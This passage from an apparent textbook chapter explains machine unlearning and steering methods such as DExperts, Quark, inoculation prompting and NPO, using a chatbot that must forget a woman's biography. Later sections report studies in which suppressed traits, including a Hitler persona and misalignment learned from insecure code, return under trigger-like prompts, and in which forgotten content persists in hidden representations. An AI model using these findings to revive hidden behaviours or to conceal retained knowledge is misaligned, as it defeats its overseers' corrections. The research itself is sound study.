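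Reisizadeh and colleagues also propose a method that repeatedly samples from the model during unlearning and adds the worst leaks to the forget set. On TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors, the method left almost no leakage in 128 samples per question. This is a large improvement, but 128 samples can't establish that an answer is impossible. For example, more than 99% of the time, the chatbot with β = 0.1 would answer the employer question 128 times without a leak.

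A text's probability reaches exactly zero only if its reward is infinitely negative, which amounts to the yes-or-no test of Khalifa and colleagues. In Korbak and colleagues' example of a chatbot that must never curse, texts with curse words get probability zero, and all others keep their original probabilities apart from the rescaling. This works if a program can recognise every forbidden text. A list of curse words makes that fairly easy, but it is harder with the woman's employer, which a text can reveal through a paraphrase, a translation or a hint.

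The probabilities in the table are also for a single prompt, and a different prompt may raise them. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) considers a model that is a mixture of a well-behaved part and a part that behaves badly under every prompt. It proves that if the two parts are sufficiently distinguishable, some prompt will make the whole model behave almost as badly as the bad part, however small that part's weight, as long as it isn't zero. *Emergence World* (2026) argues from this result and later ones on the limits of filtering that training and filters make attacks harder but can't guarantee safety on their own.

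### The other answers keep their proportions

In every column of the table, the related answer is a third as likely as the other answers combined. All these answers have the same reward, so the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. This is desirable for controllable generation, where the chatbot should answer as before except for the unwanted content. Korbak and colleagues credit this property with preserving the original model's fluency and variety.

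This can be a fault in unlearning, because removing the woman's pages from the training data would probably affect more than one answer. Suppose, with invented figures, that a retrained model names her employer with probability 0.01, gives her profession with probability 0.03, and says something else with probability 0.96. The ratio of profession answers to other answers is now 1 to 32 instead of 1 to 3, because the model had learned her profession from the same pages. Reweighting keeps the ratio at 1 to 3, so the chatbot almost stops naming her employer but reveals her profession with probability 0.25, up from 0.10.

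The company could also punish the related answer, and the right rewards would reproduce the retrained model exactly. Rafailov and colleagues show that if the reference model gives every answer some probability, the reward β log(p/p_ref) makes any chosen distribution p the optimum. With β = 0.5 and the invented figures, the rewards are about −2.05 for the memorised answer, −0.60 for the related one and +0.58 for the rest. But calculating these rewards requires the retrained model's probabilities. Without those probabilities, the company has to guess which other answers depended on the deleted pages, and by how much.

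### The same outputs from different weights

The derivation treats a model as a list of probabilities and doesn't determine which weights should produce them. Korbak and colleagues note that a given network may be unable to represent p\*.

The company could also produce p\* without changing the model. It would pass on every answer from the reference model that doesn't name the employer. If an answer names her, the company would pass it on with probability e^(−1/β), and otherwise discard it and ask the model again. For β = 0.5, it would keep about 13.5% of these answers. The answers that reach users would then follow exactly the distribution in the table. Korbak and colleagues describe this kind of filtering and fine-tuning as two ways of approximating the same target.

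Users can't tell a perfectly tuned model from this filter, but the filter is applied to an unchanged reference model, which still names the employer in 60% of its answers. Tuning does change the model's weights, but the formula doesn't determine whether that change removed the fact or only stopped the model from outputting it.

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) investigates this in hidden representations, the numbers that a model computes between its input and its output. The study trained a small decoder on each layer of models that had undergone unlearning and measured how much of the supposedly forgotten content it could recover. The test questions were kept out of the decoder's training, so it is less likely to have learned the answers itself. The content mostly remained in the hidden representations across several unlearning methods and the same three benchmarks that Reisizadeh and colleagues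 used, but the later stages of the model had become insensitive to it. A model trained to match the outputs of one that never had a capability can therefore still have that capability in its weights.

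## Steering text with a control signal

The company can screen the chatbot's finished answers and discard any that insult a user or name the woman's employer. It can also change the probabilities of the next words while the chatbot is writing. Neither approach changes the chatbot's weights. Alternatively, the company can train the chatbot to respond to a signal and then choose the signal for every conversation.

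### Changing the odds of the next word

Control codes were an early signal of this kind. CTRL, a 2019 language model, learned from documents that began with a code for some property of the text, such as its source. Users choose the kind of text by starting the prompt with the matching code. This works only for properties labelled before training, and the effect can be weak. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) tested several systems on openings that the language model GPT-2 always continued in a negative tone. When steered towards a positive tone, CTRL continued them positively 19% of the time.

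Two other methods, PPLM and GeDi, can steer a model that was not trained with control codes. PPLM runs a toxicity classifier on the model's hidden representations at each step and shifts them in the direction that lowers the toxicity score. This requires so much computing that Liu, Sap and colleagues tested PPLM on only a tenth of their prompts. GeDi uses a second language model, trained with one code for toxic text and another for harmless text. It compares the probability of each possible next word under the two codes and uses Bayes' rule to calculate how likely the text is to stay harmless if that word is added.

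DExperts uses two additional models. Liu, Sap and colleagues fine-tuned copies of GPT-2 on online comments that people had rated for toxicity. The "anti-expert" learned from about 160,000 comments that at least half of the raters had called toxic, and the "expert" from about 1.4 million that no rater had. The original model, the expert and the anti-expert all read the text so far and give each possible next token a logit, a score that the softmax function converts into a probability. Before this conversion, DExperts adds the expert's logits to the original model's and subtracts the anti-expert's:

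$$p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})=\mathrm{softmax}\big(z_t+\alpha\,(z_t^{+}-z_t^{-})\big)\;\propto\;p_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\left(\frac{p^{+}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{p^{-}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here z, z⁺ and z⁻ are the logits of the original model, the expert and the anti-expert. The strength α works like the guidance strength γ in the previous section. Suppose the chatbot has written "You are" and has three candidates for the next word, with these invented probabilities:

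| Next word | Chatbot | Expert | Anti-expert | Result, α = 1 | Result, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mistaken | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.725 | 0.792 |
| stupid | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.043 | 0.005 |
| early | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.232 | 0.203 |

For "stupid" with α = 2, the combined logit is ln 0.30 + 2(ln 0.10 − ln 0.50), or about −4.42. Exponentiating gives 0.012, and dividing by the total for all three words gives a probability of 0.005, down from 0.30 without steering.

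The relative probabilities of the harmless words have also changed. "Mistaken" was 2.5 times as likely as "early" and is now 3.9 times as likely, because the expert and the anti-expert differ in more than rudeness and the formula uses every difference between them. Liu, Sap and colleagues reduce this problem by training both on comments from the same collection, so that the general style of online comments largely cancels out. They also restrict the choice to words that are already fairly probable under the original model. Otherwise an odd word could be chosen just because the anti-expert gives it a tiny probability.

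The DExperts paper measured toxicity by giving GPT-2 Large 10,000 harmless openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of web text, and sampling 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each. Google's Perspective API, an automatic classifier, scored the results. GPT-2 wrote at least one toxic continuation for 52.0% of the openings, and DExperts reduced this to 12.8%. The expert on its own still produced one for 46.4%, so good examples did little without the contrast to bad ones. Using the anti-expert without an expert lowered the rate to 19.1%, but the text became less fluent and less varied. DExperts needed only about 650 toxic comments and three minutes of fine-tuning to do roughly as well as GeDi.

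DExperts needs only the original model's output probabilities, so it also works on models whose weights are secret. Liu, Sap and colleagues used it to steer GPT-3 Ada through OpenAI's interface, which returned only the 100 most likely tokens at each step, and reduced the same measure from 51.5% to 11.1%.

Reversing the sign of α reverses the effect. One pair of experts, trained on positive and negative film reviews, could make either 94% or fewer than 4% of the continuations of neutral openings positive, depending on the sign. The original model can still write both kinds of text, and α determines which kind appears.

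The company could also build an anti-expert for the woman's biography to hide her address in the original model's output. But it would have to train the anti-expert on her pages, so a second model would then contain her address.

### Prompts and filters as unlearning

Adding an instruction to the prompt takes less compute than running an extra model, and some researchers have used prompts for unlearning. In *A Survey on Generative Model Unlearning*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call methods that change only the input or the sampling "non-parametric" unlearning. Yoon and colleagues, as described earlier, would not call these methods unlearning.

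*In-Context Unlearning* (2023) applies the idea to classification, where a language model assigns a label to a text. The prompt contains the example to be forgotten with a wrong label, followed by two to six other examples with correct labels. Four or six usually work best. Tests that varied each part of the prompt separately found that the wrong label is essential, so adding more examples isn't enough. The method is hard to extend to the woman's biography because a biography has no label to reverse.

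Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024), in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, compared simple prompts and filters with fine-tuning on three unlearning benchmarks. For one, a set of 300 questions about the *Harry Potter* books, they told each model to answer as if it had never known the books and not to mention having unlearned anything. GPT-4 rated how familiar each answer was with the books. The instruction halved the familiarity score of Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, but 20 steps of fine-tuning reduced it more. Larger models followed the instruction better, and GPT-4 with the prompt beat all the Llama 2 models, including the fine-tuned ones. The instruction also lowered Llama 2 7B's accuracy on HellaSwag, a common-sense test unrelated to the books, from 57.7% to 18.9%. After fine-tuning, its accuracy was 55.7%.

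On TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, the instruction had no effect on the model's answers, so Thaker and colleagues turned to filters on the output. With 20 authors to forget, a filter that searched for their names blocked 92% of the answers it should have blocked and none of the others. GPT-4 did about as well when asked whether an answer contained information about any of these authors. Llama 2 7B was a poor filter, blocking 92.5% of the unwanted answers but letting through only 21% of the others.

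Keyword search does well on TOFU because almost every question names exactly one author. The woman's case is harder because someone could ask which illness the person at a certain address had, and neither the question nor a one-word answer would contain her name. Thaker and colleagues conclude that a good benchmark should be too hard for a keyword filter.

The remaining benchmark, WMDP, uses multiple-choice questions to test knowledge that could help someone build biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. A filter can't detect a dangerous answer from a single letter, so Thaker and colleagues filtered the questions instead. If Llama 2 7B classified a question as unsuitable for a general college exam, they prompted the main model to give a wrong answer. This reduced accuracy on the biology questions from 63.7% to 47.5%, while RMU, an unlearning method that changes the weights,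 reduced it to 31.2%. Random guessing gives 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was almost the same with the filter (56.6%) and RMU (57.1%).

More elaborate guardrails have since done better. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), which compares how research ideas turn out in practice, includes a project in which four GPT-4 sessions with different roles jointly answer, deflect or filter each question. Accuracy fell to between 24.6% and 27.2% on all three WMDP subjects, close to guessing, and dropped by about three percentage points on MMLU. The two studies' figures are hard to compare, since the simple prompt scored 1.92 out of 10 for conversation quality in this project but 6.81 in the experiments of Thaker and colleagues.

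All these results assume that users ask ordinary questions, have no access to the weights and don't try to trick the model. Thaker and colleagues acknowledge that prompts may be easier to defeat than fine-tuning, but point out that attackers have also recovered content from fine-tuned models. Their main complaint is that most unlearning benchmarks measure only outputs. If a keyword filter can pass a test, passing it is no evidence that the content has been removed from the weights.

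### Training a model to follow the signal

The company can also train the chatbot to recognise a signal for good behaviour. Quark, which Lu and colleagues call an unlearning method, does this by repeating three steps: exploration, quantization and learning.

It begins with a pool of answers from the original model, each with a score from a reward function. For toxicity, the reward is high when the Perspective API rates the answer as harmless. In the quantization step, Quark sorts the pool by reward and divides it into equal groups, five in the toxicity experiments. Each group has its own reward token, from c₁ for the worst fifth to c₅ for the best. In the learning step, Quark adds the matching token to each prompt and trains the model to predict the answer that belongs to it. In the exploration step, the model answers the training prompts with c₅ in the input, and the new answers join the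 pool. Quark then sorts the larger pool again. Written with K groups, the learning objective is

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{k\sim U(1,K)}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}^k}\Big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x,c_k)-\beta\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t},c_k)\big)\Big]$$

𝒟ᵏ is the group of answers with token c_k, and U(1,K) means training draws all groups equally often. The first term is ordinary language-model training, so Quark doesn't need the extra model that many reinforcement-learning methods use to keep training stable. The KL penalty compares the two models in the opposite order from RLHF, so it discourages giving near-zero probability to any word that the reference model might use.

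Lu and colleagues repeated the toxicity test of Liu, Sap and colleagues with the same 10,000 openings and 25 continuations for each. They also tested openings for short stories, which Quark had not seen in training. The table gives the probability that at least one of the 25 is toxic. Perplexity measures how poorly a larger model, GPT-2 XL, predicts the text, and lower values suggest more fluent writing. DAPT is further training on the least toxic 2% of a web collection. PPO is a reinforcement-learning algorithm common in RLHF, used here with a KL penalty.

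| Method | Toxic sample, web openings | Toxic sample, story openings | Perplexity, web openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.520 | 0.610 | 11.31 |
| PPLM | 0.518 | 0.590 | 32.58 |
| DAPT | 0.360 | 0.363 | 31.21 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 0.050 | 60.03 |
| DExperts | 0.128 | 0.156 | 32.41 |
| PPO | 0.044 | 0.048 | 14.27 |
| Quark | 0.035 | 0.018 | 12.47 |

The two methods that trained the model against a reward, PPO and Quark, reduced toxicity the most on both sets of openings. Their advantage in fluency is smaller than it looks, because the figures come from two papers that seem to have measured perplexity differently. Lu and colleagues took the figures for PPLM, DAPT, GeDi and DExperts on the web openings from the earlier paper, which reports a perplexity of 25.45 for plain GPT-2, while their own paper reports 11.31. When each method is compared with the GPT-2 figure from the same paper,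 DExperts raised perplexity by 27%, PPO by 26% and Quark by 10%.

The toxicity scores also favour Quark somewhat, because it trained on openings from the same collection and on scores from the classifier that later graded it. Human judges saw smaller differences. On the web openings, they rated Quark's text less toxic than DExperts' text in 14% of comparisons and more toxic in 10%. Quark and PPO tied at 12% each.

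If the samples are independent, a 0.035 probability of at least one toxic output in 25 samples means that a single sample has at least a 0.14% chance of being toxic. On prompts like these, a chatbot that writes a million replies would produce at least 1,400 toxic ones.

### What Quark unlearns

Lu and colleagues describe Quark as "Reinforced [Un]learning" in their paper's title and compare it to editing a model, but with rewards as the target instead of data points. They used it to make GPT-2 "unlearn" negative sentiment and, in a separate run, positive sentiment, but the second run does not show that the model forgot what happiness is.

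Quark trains on every reward level, including the lowest. If an insult falls in the worst fifth, the first term of the objective makes it more probable whenever c₁ is in the input. The company would always use c₅, but the model can still write toxic text when given c₁. Lu and colleagues found that toxicity fell under all five tokens during training, but at every stage c₁ gave the most toxic text and c₅ the least. The overall fall probably happened because new answers, generated with c₅, were added to the pool and gradually made even its worst fifth milder.

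Lu and colleagues also tried training on the best fifth alone. The probability of a toxic sample fell further, from 0.035 to 0.014 on their validation prompts. But perplexity rose from 12.7 to 21.9, and the share of distinct word pairs in the text, a measure of variety, dropped from 0.79 to 0.43. The researchers suspect the model overfitted to a narrow set of answers. Training on the bad answers too, each with the right label, kept the writing fluent and varied.

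Lu and colleagues suggest erasing the tokens for the low reward levels before publishing the model. This is easy because each token has its own row in the table that converts tokens to numbers. They expect it to make toxic text rarer but not to eliminate it. The rest of the network keeps whatever it learned from the toxic answers, and someone with the weights could look for another input that has the same effect as c₁.

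### Labelling the training data from the start

Quark starts with a finished model, but Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used labels from the beginning of training in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They split documents into sentences, scored each sentence with an automatic toxicity classifier and put a "good" or "bad" token in front of it. The model learned to predict both kinds of text. To generate text, they started the output with the "good" token. In the toxicity and personal-data tests, they also set the probability of both tokens to zero during sampling, which stopped the model from producing the "bad" token partway through a text (*Aligning language models with human preferences*, 2024).

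The models had 124 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and were trained on 3.3 billion tokens. The average toxicity score of 4,096 samples fell from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011 with labelling. A model trained on toxic text with warning labels also produced less toxic text than one trained on data with the toxic documents removed. However, documents were filtered by their average score, so some toxic sentences could remain.

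The personal-data experiment is closer to the woman's complaint. A program searched the models' output for names, addresses, phone numbers and similar details, and the score was the number found per character. Models that had the labels throughout training scored 0.0013. The score was 0.0018 when the labels came only in the second half of training, and 0.0023 when they came only in the last tenth. Korbak, Shi and colleagues describe the usual practice of training first and correcting later as learning unwanted behaviour and then having to unlearn it.

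They also had another language model write prompts designed to provoke bad output, building on its most successful attempts over ten rounds. On personal data, the model trained with labels throughout took ten rounds to reach the score that the fine-tuned model had after one. But its scores kept rising with each round, with no clear sign of levelling off.

The company can apply this method to a chatbot it has already trained only in the weaker form that adds labels late. Korbak, Shi and colleagues want the model to learn from undesirable text without imitating it, not to remove anything. If the woman's pages were in the training data, her address would carry the "bad" label, and prompting the model with that token might be a good way to retrieve it.

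### Tying a trait to a training prompt

Inoculation prompting reverses this arrangement by attaching the signal to the unwanted behaviour and making good behaviour the default. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a dataset of mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. A developer who wants the model to learn only the capitals begins every fine-tuning example with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." When the developer later removes this instruction, the model answers in English and still often uses capitals. Tan and colleagues think this works because the instruction makes the Spanish answers more predictable to the model, so training puts less pressure on it to change how it writes in general.

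The method suits a company that has useful training data with an unwanted trait. In a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on 24,000 Reddit replies selected for being both persuasive and toxic. During training, they added an instruction to write a mean or harassing reply, so no one had to sort the replies into good and bad. With four of the five instructions they tried, the model harassed people less than a model trained without any of these instructions and given a safety instruction only at test time.

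But someone has to know the unwanted trait in advance, and the wording of the instruction matters. In another experiment, on flattery, Wichers and colleagues found that "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond". Instructions that strongly elicit a trait before training usually suppress it better afterwards. This is a problem for harmful traits. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that instructions often fail to elicit them at all, perhaps because the model refuses. The paper proposes replacing the prompt with adapters, which are small trainable modules.

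The trait can also come back when someone asks for it. Inoculation made two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested more likely to follow requests for the bad behaviour. The Reddit model was an exception and wrote less harassing replies even when asked to be mean. Tan and colleagues found that prompts could bring back inoculated traits fairly easily, and they cite this as a difference between inoculation and unlearning.

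### When the signal changes by accident

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied what behavior remains in inoculated models. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 questions whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers to a question in the format of those examples. They then trained ten models with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Inoculation failed in one. Of the other nine, four never claimed to be Hitler when the instruction was absent, and three did so in at most 1% of answers.

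With the instruction restored, the nine models claimed to be Hitler in nearly 100% of answers. Other prompts also revived the persona. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never gave the name and others gave it 90% of the time. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters brought the persona back at substantial rates. The result depends on the training prompt, though. When Dubiński and colleagues trained with a different inoculation prompt, they suppressed the persona in every run, and only very similar prompts revived it.

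In production, companies often train a model on its own answers, which may help. Most of these experiments used text from elsewhere. Dubiński and colleagues compared the two using deliberately false answers to trivia questions, then asked unrelated questions with the inoculation prompt restored. GPT-4.1 gave harmful or hostile answers 21.6% of the time after training on another model's text and 11.6% after training on its own. In the second case, harmless and opposite versions of the prompt no longer had any effect. Training on its own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 considerably, but not Qwen3-32B.

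Users can sometimes trigger unwanted behaviour tied to a special token even if they can't type the token. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested a "quarantine" token of this kind. Every prompt that contained it increased misbehaviour, as expected, but prompts that negated it or replaced it with English synonyms often did so too, with large differences between training runs. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Prompts revive a behaviour most strongly when they put the model in an internal state close to the one the training prompt produces. This similarity predicts the effect better than similar wording does, so a company can't rely on a list of forbidden phrases to block the behaviour. These tests didn't include Quark or the "good" and "bad" tokens, which also tie unwanted text to a token.

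*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes a possible repair. After inoculation, developers restore the old prompt and train the model to answer as it would without that prompt. This training targets the known trigger, so the study also tests paraphrases and other indirect prompts.

Models can learn such a connection even if no one designs a signal. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions. When the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 25%. In another run, they trained the model on insecure code first and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. This reduced the rate with the Python prompt to 0.41%, still about ten times the rate without it. Testing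 only ordinary questions would have missed most of the problem in both cases.

### When a control signal is the right choice

A control signal works well when the same output is welcome in one conversation and unwelcome in another. For example, the chatbot still has to handle insults when it translates or moderates text, and a model that had really unlearned them couldn't do either job well. With DExperts, the company could lower α, the steering strength, for translation requests and restore it afterwards.

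Control signals also suit rules that change often. If another person complains, the company can add her name to a filter within minutes, and it can remove the name if a court later finds that the public has a right to the information. Undoing a change to the weights is harder unless the company keeps a copy of the old model, which still contains all the information that unlearning was meant to remove.

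Control signals protect only models that the company runs itself. Thaker and colleagues similarly argue that if people already have copies of the original model, changing the company's version doesn't remove the data from those copies. They therefore think privacy unlearning makes sense mainly for models that users reach through an interface, where filters and fine-tuning could both produce acceptable answers. That argument addresses what users see, but not theft of the weights or the EDPB's concern about direct extraction.

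Changing the weights can be cheaper in the long term. DExperts runs two extra models for every word, and the company pays for them as long as the chatbot is in use. Filters may also become slower and less accurate as the list of forbidden subjects grows. Thaker and colleagues suggest using a prompt until the company can fine-tune the model. The chatbot's answers under that prompt, given as if it had never heard of the woman, could then serve as training examples.

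## Training on unwanted examples, from gradient ascent to preference losses

Bad examples are easier to collect than good ones, so several methods train the model only on unwanted text, to make that text less probable. The simplest method, gradient ascent, soon ruins the model. Many later methods use a loss from preference tuning to prevent this.

### A cheap substitute for RLHF

Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, proposed unlearning as an alternative to RLHF for developers who can't afford good examples. They argue that such developers should stop harmful answers first, because a single one can lose a user's trust. They leave Quark out of their discussion because it also requires good examples. They also drop the retraining standard and aim instead for harmless answers to harmful prompts and unchanged answers to ordinary ones.

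Their loss has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}=\epsilon_1\sum_{(x,y)\in F}\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\;-\;\epsilon_2\sum_{x\in F}\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y'\in Y}\log p_\theta(y'\mid x)\;+\;\epsilon_3\sum_{(x,y)\in N}\sum_t\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

F is a set of harmful questions with harmful answers, Y is a set of answers to unrelated questions, and N is a set of ordinary questions and answers. Minimising the ε₁ term makes the harmful answers less probable, which amounts to gradient ascent on the ordinary training loss. The ε₂ term trains the model to answer harmful questions with irrelevant but grammatical text. The ε₃ term keeps the model close to the reference model on ordinary questions, using a KL divergence with its arguments in the same order as in Quark.

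Yao and colleagues compared this with full RLHF on OPT-1.3B, a small open model from Meta. Both methods used PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection of questions with harmful and harmless answers, but only RLHF used the harmless answers. A moderation model judged the trained models' answers to 200 harmful prompts from training and 200 new ones. Diversity is the share of distinct tokens in the answers to new harmful prompts. Utility is a reward model's score for answers to ordinary questions, and higher is better.

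| Method | Harmful, training prompts | Harmful, new prompts | Diversity | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47% | 53% | 0.804 | −3.60 |
| Full RLHF | 4% | 7.5% | 0.876 | −3.21 |
| Gradient ascent | 1% | 3% | 0.101 | −3.84 |
| Gradient ascent with irrelevant answers | 6% | 7% | 0.818 | −2.98 |
| Gradient ascent with a fixed refusal | 1% | 3% | 0.816 | −3.26 |

All the unlearning runs included the term that preserves ordinary answers. Unlearning took about 2% of the computing time of RLHF on the same processor. Gradient ascent gave harmful answers less often than RLHF on both sets of prompts. The version with irrelevant answers did better than RLHF only on the new prompts, by one answer out of 200.

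The diversity score was low because, after gradient ascent, the model often answered harmful questions with blank space or nonsense, which the moderation model classified as harmless. Yao and colleagues say they expect nothing better, since no example shows the model what a good answer looks like. They got a similar result when they made Llama 2 7B unlearn the text of a *Harry Potter* book. The share of prompts that extracted the text fell from 81% to zero, but the model mostly printed the same character over and over.

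Replacing the irrelevant answers with the sentence "I can't assist it." produced readable output and an equally low rate of harmful responses. This is a simple fix for the nonsense, but it gives the model a preferred answer, so this version is close to ordinary refusal training.

Yao and colleagues' other observations suggest that the model learned to recognise certain prompts. If the harmful examples were questions and the ordinary ones were passages from books, the format alone could determine the model's response, so they used questions for both. They also trained the model to unlearn false answers to misleading questions, and the rate of false answers fell from about 60% to about 10%. They explain that the model only has to recognise which kind of question to leave unanswered, which doesn't require the right answers.

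They also found that the loss on the forget set is a poor guide to progress. After about 200 batches the loss had risen above 60, so the exact harmful answers in the training data had become extremely improbable. But the model still gave harmful answers in different wording, and stopped only after about 1,000 batches. Similarly, even if the exact sentences on the woman's pages became extremely improbable, the company's chatbot might still reveal what they say.

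### Which bad examples are worth unlearning

Yao and colleagues treat all harmful examples alike. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Machine Unlearning for Cost-Efficient Preference Alignment*, calculate how much each one helps. Let J(θ) be the model's expected reward, a measure of how well its answers match people's preferences. If developers unlearn a text y with weight ω while keeping the model's weights close to their old values, the reward changes by approximately

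$$\Delta J\approx-\frac{\omega}{2}\,\nabla_\theta J(\theta)^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y)$$

The gradient of J is the direction in which a small change to the weights increases the reward fastest. The gradient of log p is the direction that makes the bad text more probable. Unlearning the text improves the model if these directions are roughly opposite and harms it if they are the same. For example, unlearning a rude reply that also solves the user's problem might do harm, because the model could become less likely to solve the problem as well as less likely to be rude.

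Feng, Li and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 by drawing 150 groups of 32 bad examples from each of three datasets and unlearning each group separately. They used groups because unlearning one example changes the model too little to measure. Unlearning some groups improved the model's alignment, by very different amounts, and unlearning others made it worse.

U2A (Unlearning to Align) gives each example its own weight and searches for the weights that maximise the reward. A penalty on the sum of the weights' square roots favours solutions in which most weights are zero, so developers unlearn only a few examples. The search requires a way to calculate the reward, usually a reward model trained on human comparisons, so U2A loses some of the savings in resources that made unlearning attractive.

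U2A is better suited to unlearning the insults than the biography. If unlearning one of the woman's pages doesn't increase the reward, U2A may give that page a weight of zero, even though her complaint covers that page too.

### Why gradient ascent collapses

In ordinary training, the gradient shrinks as the model improves. If the model assigns probability p to the correct next word, the derivative of log p with respect to that word's logit is 1 − p, which is only 0.01 when p is 0.99.

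Gradient ascent reverses the sign of the ordinary training gradient but keeps its size, which is 1 − p for the logit of an unwanted word with probability p. The gradient therefore grows towards 1 as the word becomes less probable. At a probability of 0.001 its size is 0.999, although the model has almost stopped producing the word. Log p also has no lower limit, so the training never reaches a minimum. The weights keep changing for as long as the training continues, and the model uses the same weights to produce the rest of its language.

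Zhang and colleagues call the result catastrophic collapse. In their experiments, general performance quickly dropped to zero. The model briefly became more similar to a retrained model, then less similar because, unlike a retrained model, it wrote gibberish. When forgetting 1% of the training data, gradient ascent came closest to the retrained model at the sixth training step.

The company would have difficulty identifying the right moment to stop. Zhang and colleagues found that this moment varies from case to case without a clear pattern, and they identified it with the help of a retrained model, which the company doesn't have.

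### From DPO to NPO

Negative preference optimization (NPO) adds a brake. It is the DPO loss without the preferred answer's term, and the texts in the forget set serve as the rejected answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{F}\big[\log\sigma(-\beta\log\rho)\big]=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{F}\big[\log(1+\rho^{\beta})\big],\qquad \rho=\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

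Here ρ is the answer's current probability divided by its probability under the reference model. The two forms are equal because −log σ(−t) = log(1 + eᵗ). Unlike log p, this loss can't fall below zero.

For a very small β, ρ^β is approximately 1 + β log ρ. The loss for one answer then becomes

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log(2+\beta\log\rho)\approx\frac{2}{\beta}\log 2+\log\rho$$

The term with log 2 doesn't depend on the model's weights, and log ρ differs from log p only by another constant. So NPO turns into gradient ascent as β approaches zero.

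For any larger β, the gradient is the gradient of log p, as in gradient ascent, multiplied by a weight:

$$w=\frac{2\rho^{\beta}}{1+\rho^{\beta}}$$

With β = 0.1, the weight changes as follows:

| log ρ | Probability of the answer | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | same as in the reference model | 1 |
| −10 | about 22,000 times lower | 0.54 |
| −50 | about 5 × 10²¹ times lower | 0.013 |

The weight falls substantially only when log ρ is very negative, but ρ compares the probabilities of whole answers, so the change per token is much smaller. In an answer of 50 tokens, log ρ = −10 means that each token has on average 82% of its former probability, and log ρ = −50 means 37%. A larger β makes the weight fall sooner. With β = 0.5, it is already 0.013 at log ρ = −10.

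Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a simple classifier, gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point in proportion to the number of training steps, while NPO moves them in proportion to the logarithm of that number. NPO still has no natural stopping point, because its loss is lowest when the unwanted answer has zero probability. Longer training therefore keeps lowering that probability, though ever more slowly, whereas RLHF with a finite reward leaves the answer some probability. The NPO loss also has no term for other answers. In practice, developers add a retain loss, which is ordinary training on examples the model should keep.

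### Forgetting invented authors

Most comparisons of these methods use TOFU, short for Task of Fictitious Unlearning. It contains 20 question-and-answer pairs, written by GPT-4, about each of 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 200 authors and then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. Since the authors don't exist, the model can only have learned about them from this fine-tuning. The fine-tuning is also short enough to repeat without the forgotten authors, which gives researchers the retrained model they lack in real cases.

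For each question, TOFU computes a truth ratio, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to the correct answer and to altered, false versions. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then checks whether the truth ratios of the unlearned and the retrained model could plausibly come from the same distribution. The test's p-value is called forget quality, and researchers usually count anything above 0.05 as success. A separate score, model utility, combines performance on the remaining authors, real authors and general facts.

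A high p-value only means that the test found no difference, and the test is less likely to detect one when there are few questions. The 1% task covers two authors and 40 questions. A model that hasn't unlearned anything has a forget quality of about 10⁻⁴ on this task and 10⁻²⁰ on the 10% task.

Zhang and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B. With 5% of the authors to forget, only versions of NPO had a forget quality above 0.05. At 10%, only NPO with a retain loss did so while keeping most of the model's utility, and it was again the only method to pass at 20% and 30%. At 50%, its forget quality was about 0.001, but giving the retain loss five times the weight of the NPO term raised this above 0.05. Utility was then above 0.55, compared with about 0.62 before unlearning. A weight of twelve gave similar results with 90% to forget.

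The retain loss improved forgetting as well as utility, which surprised the researchers. On the 10% task, forget quality rose as they increased the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 2, then fell at 5. They suspect that the retain loss preserves the form of a good answer while NPO removes the particular fact. The model then writes a fluent sentence with the wrong name in it, as a retrained model would.

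TOFU is easier than the woman's case in one respect, because the model learned about the invented authors from a small, separate set of questions just before unlearning. The chatbot learned the woman's biography during its main training, mixed with all its other data.

### Preferring "I don't know"

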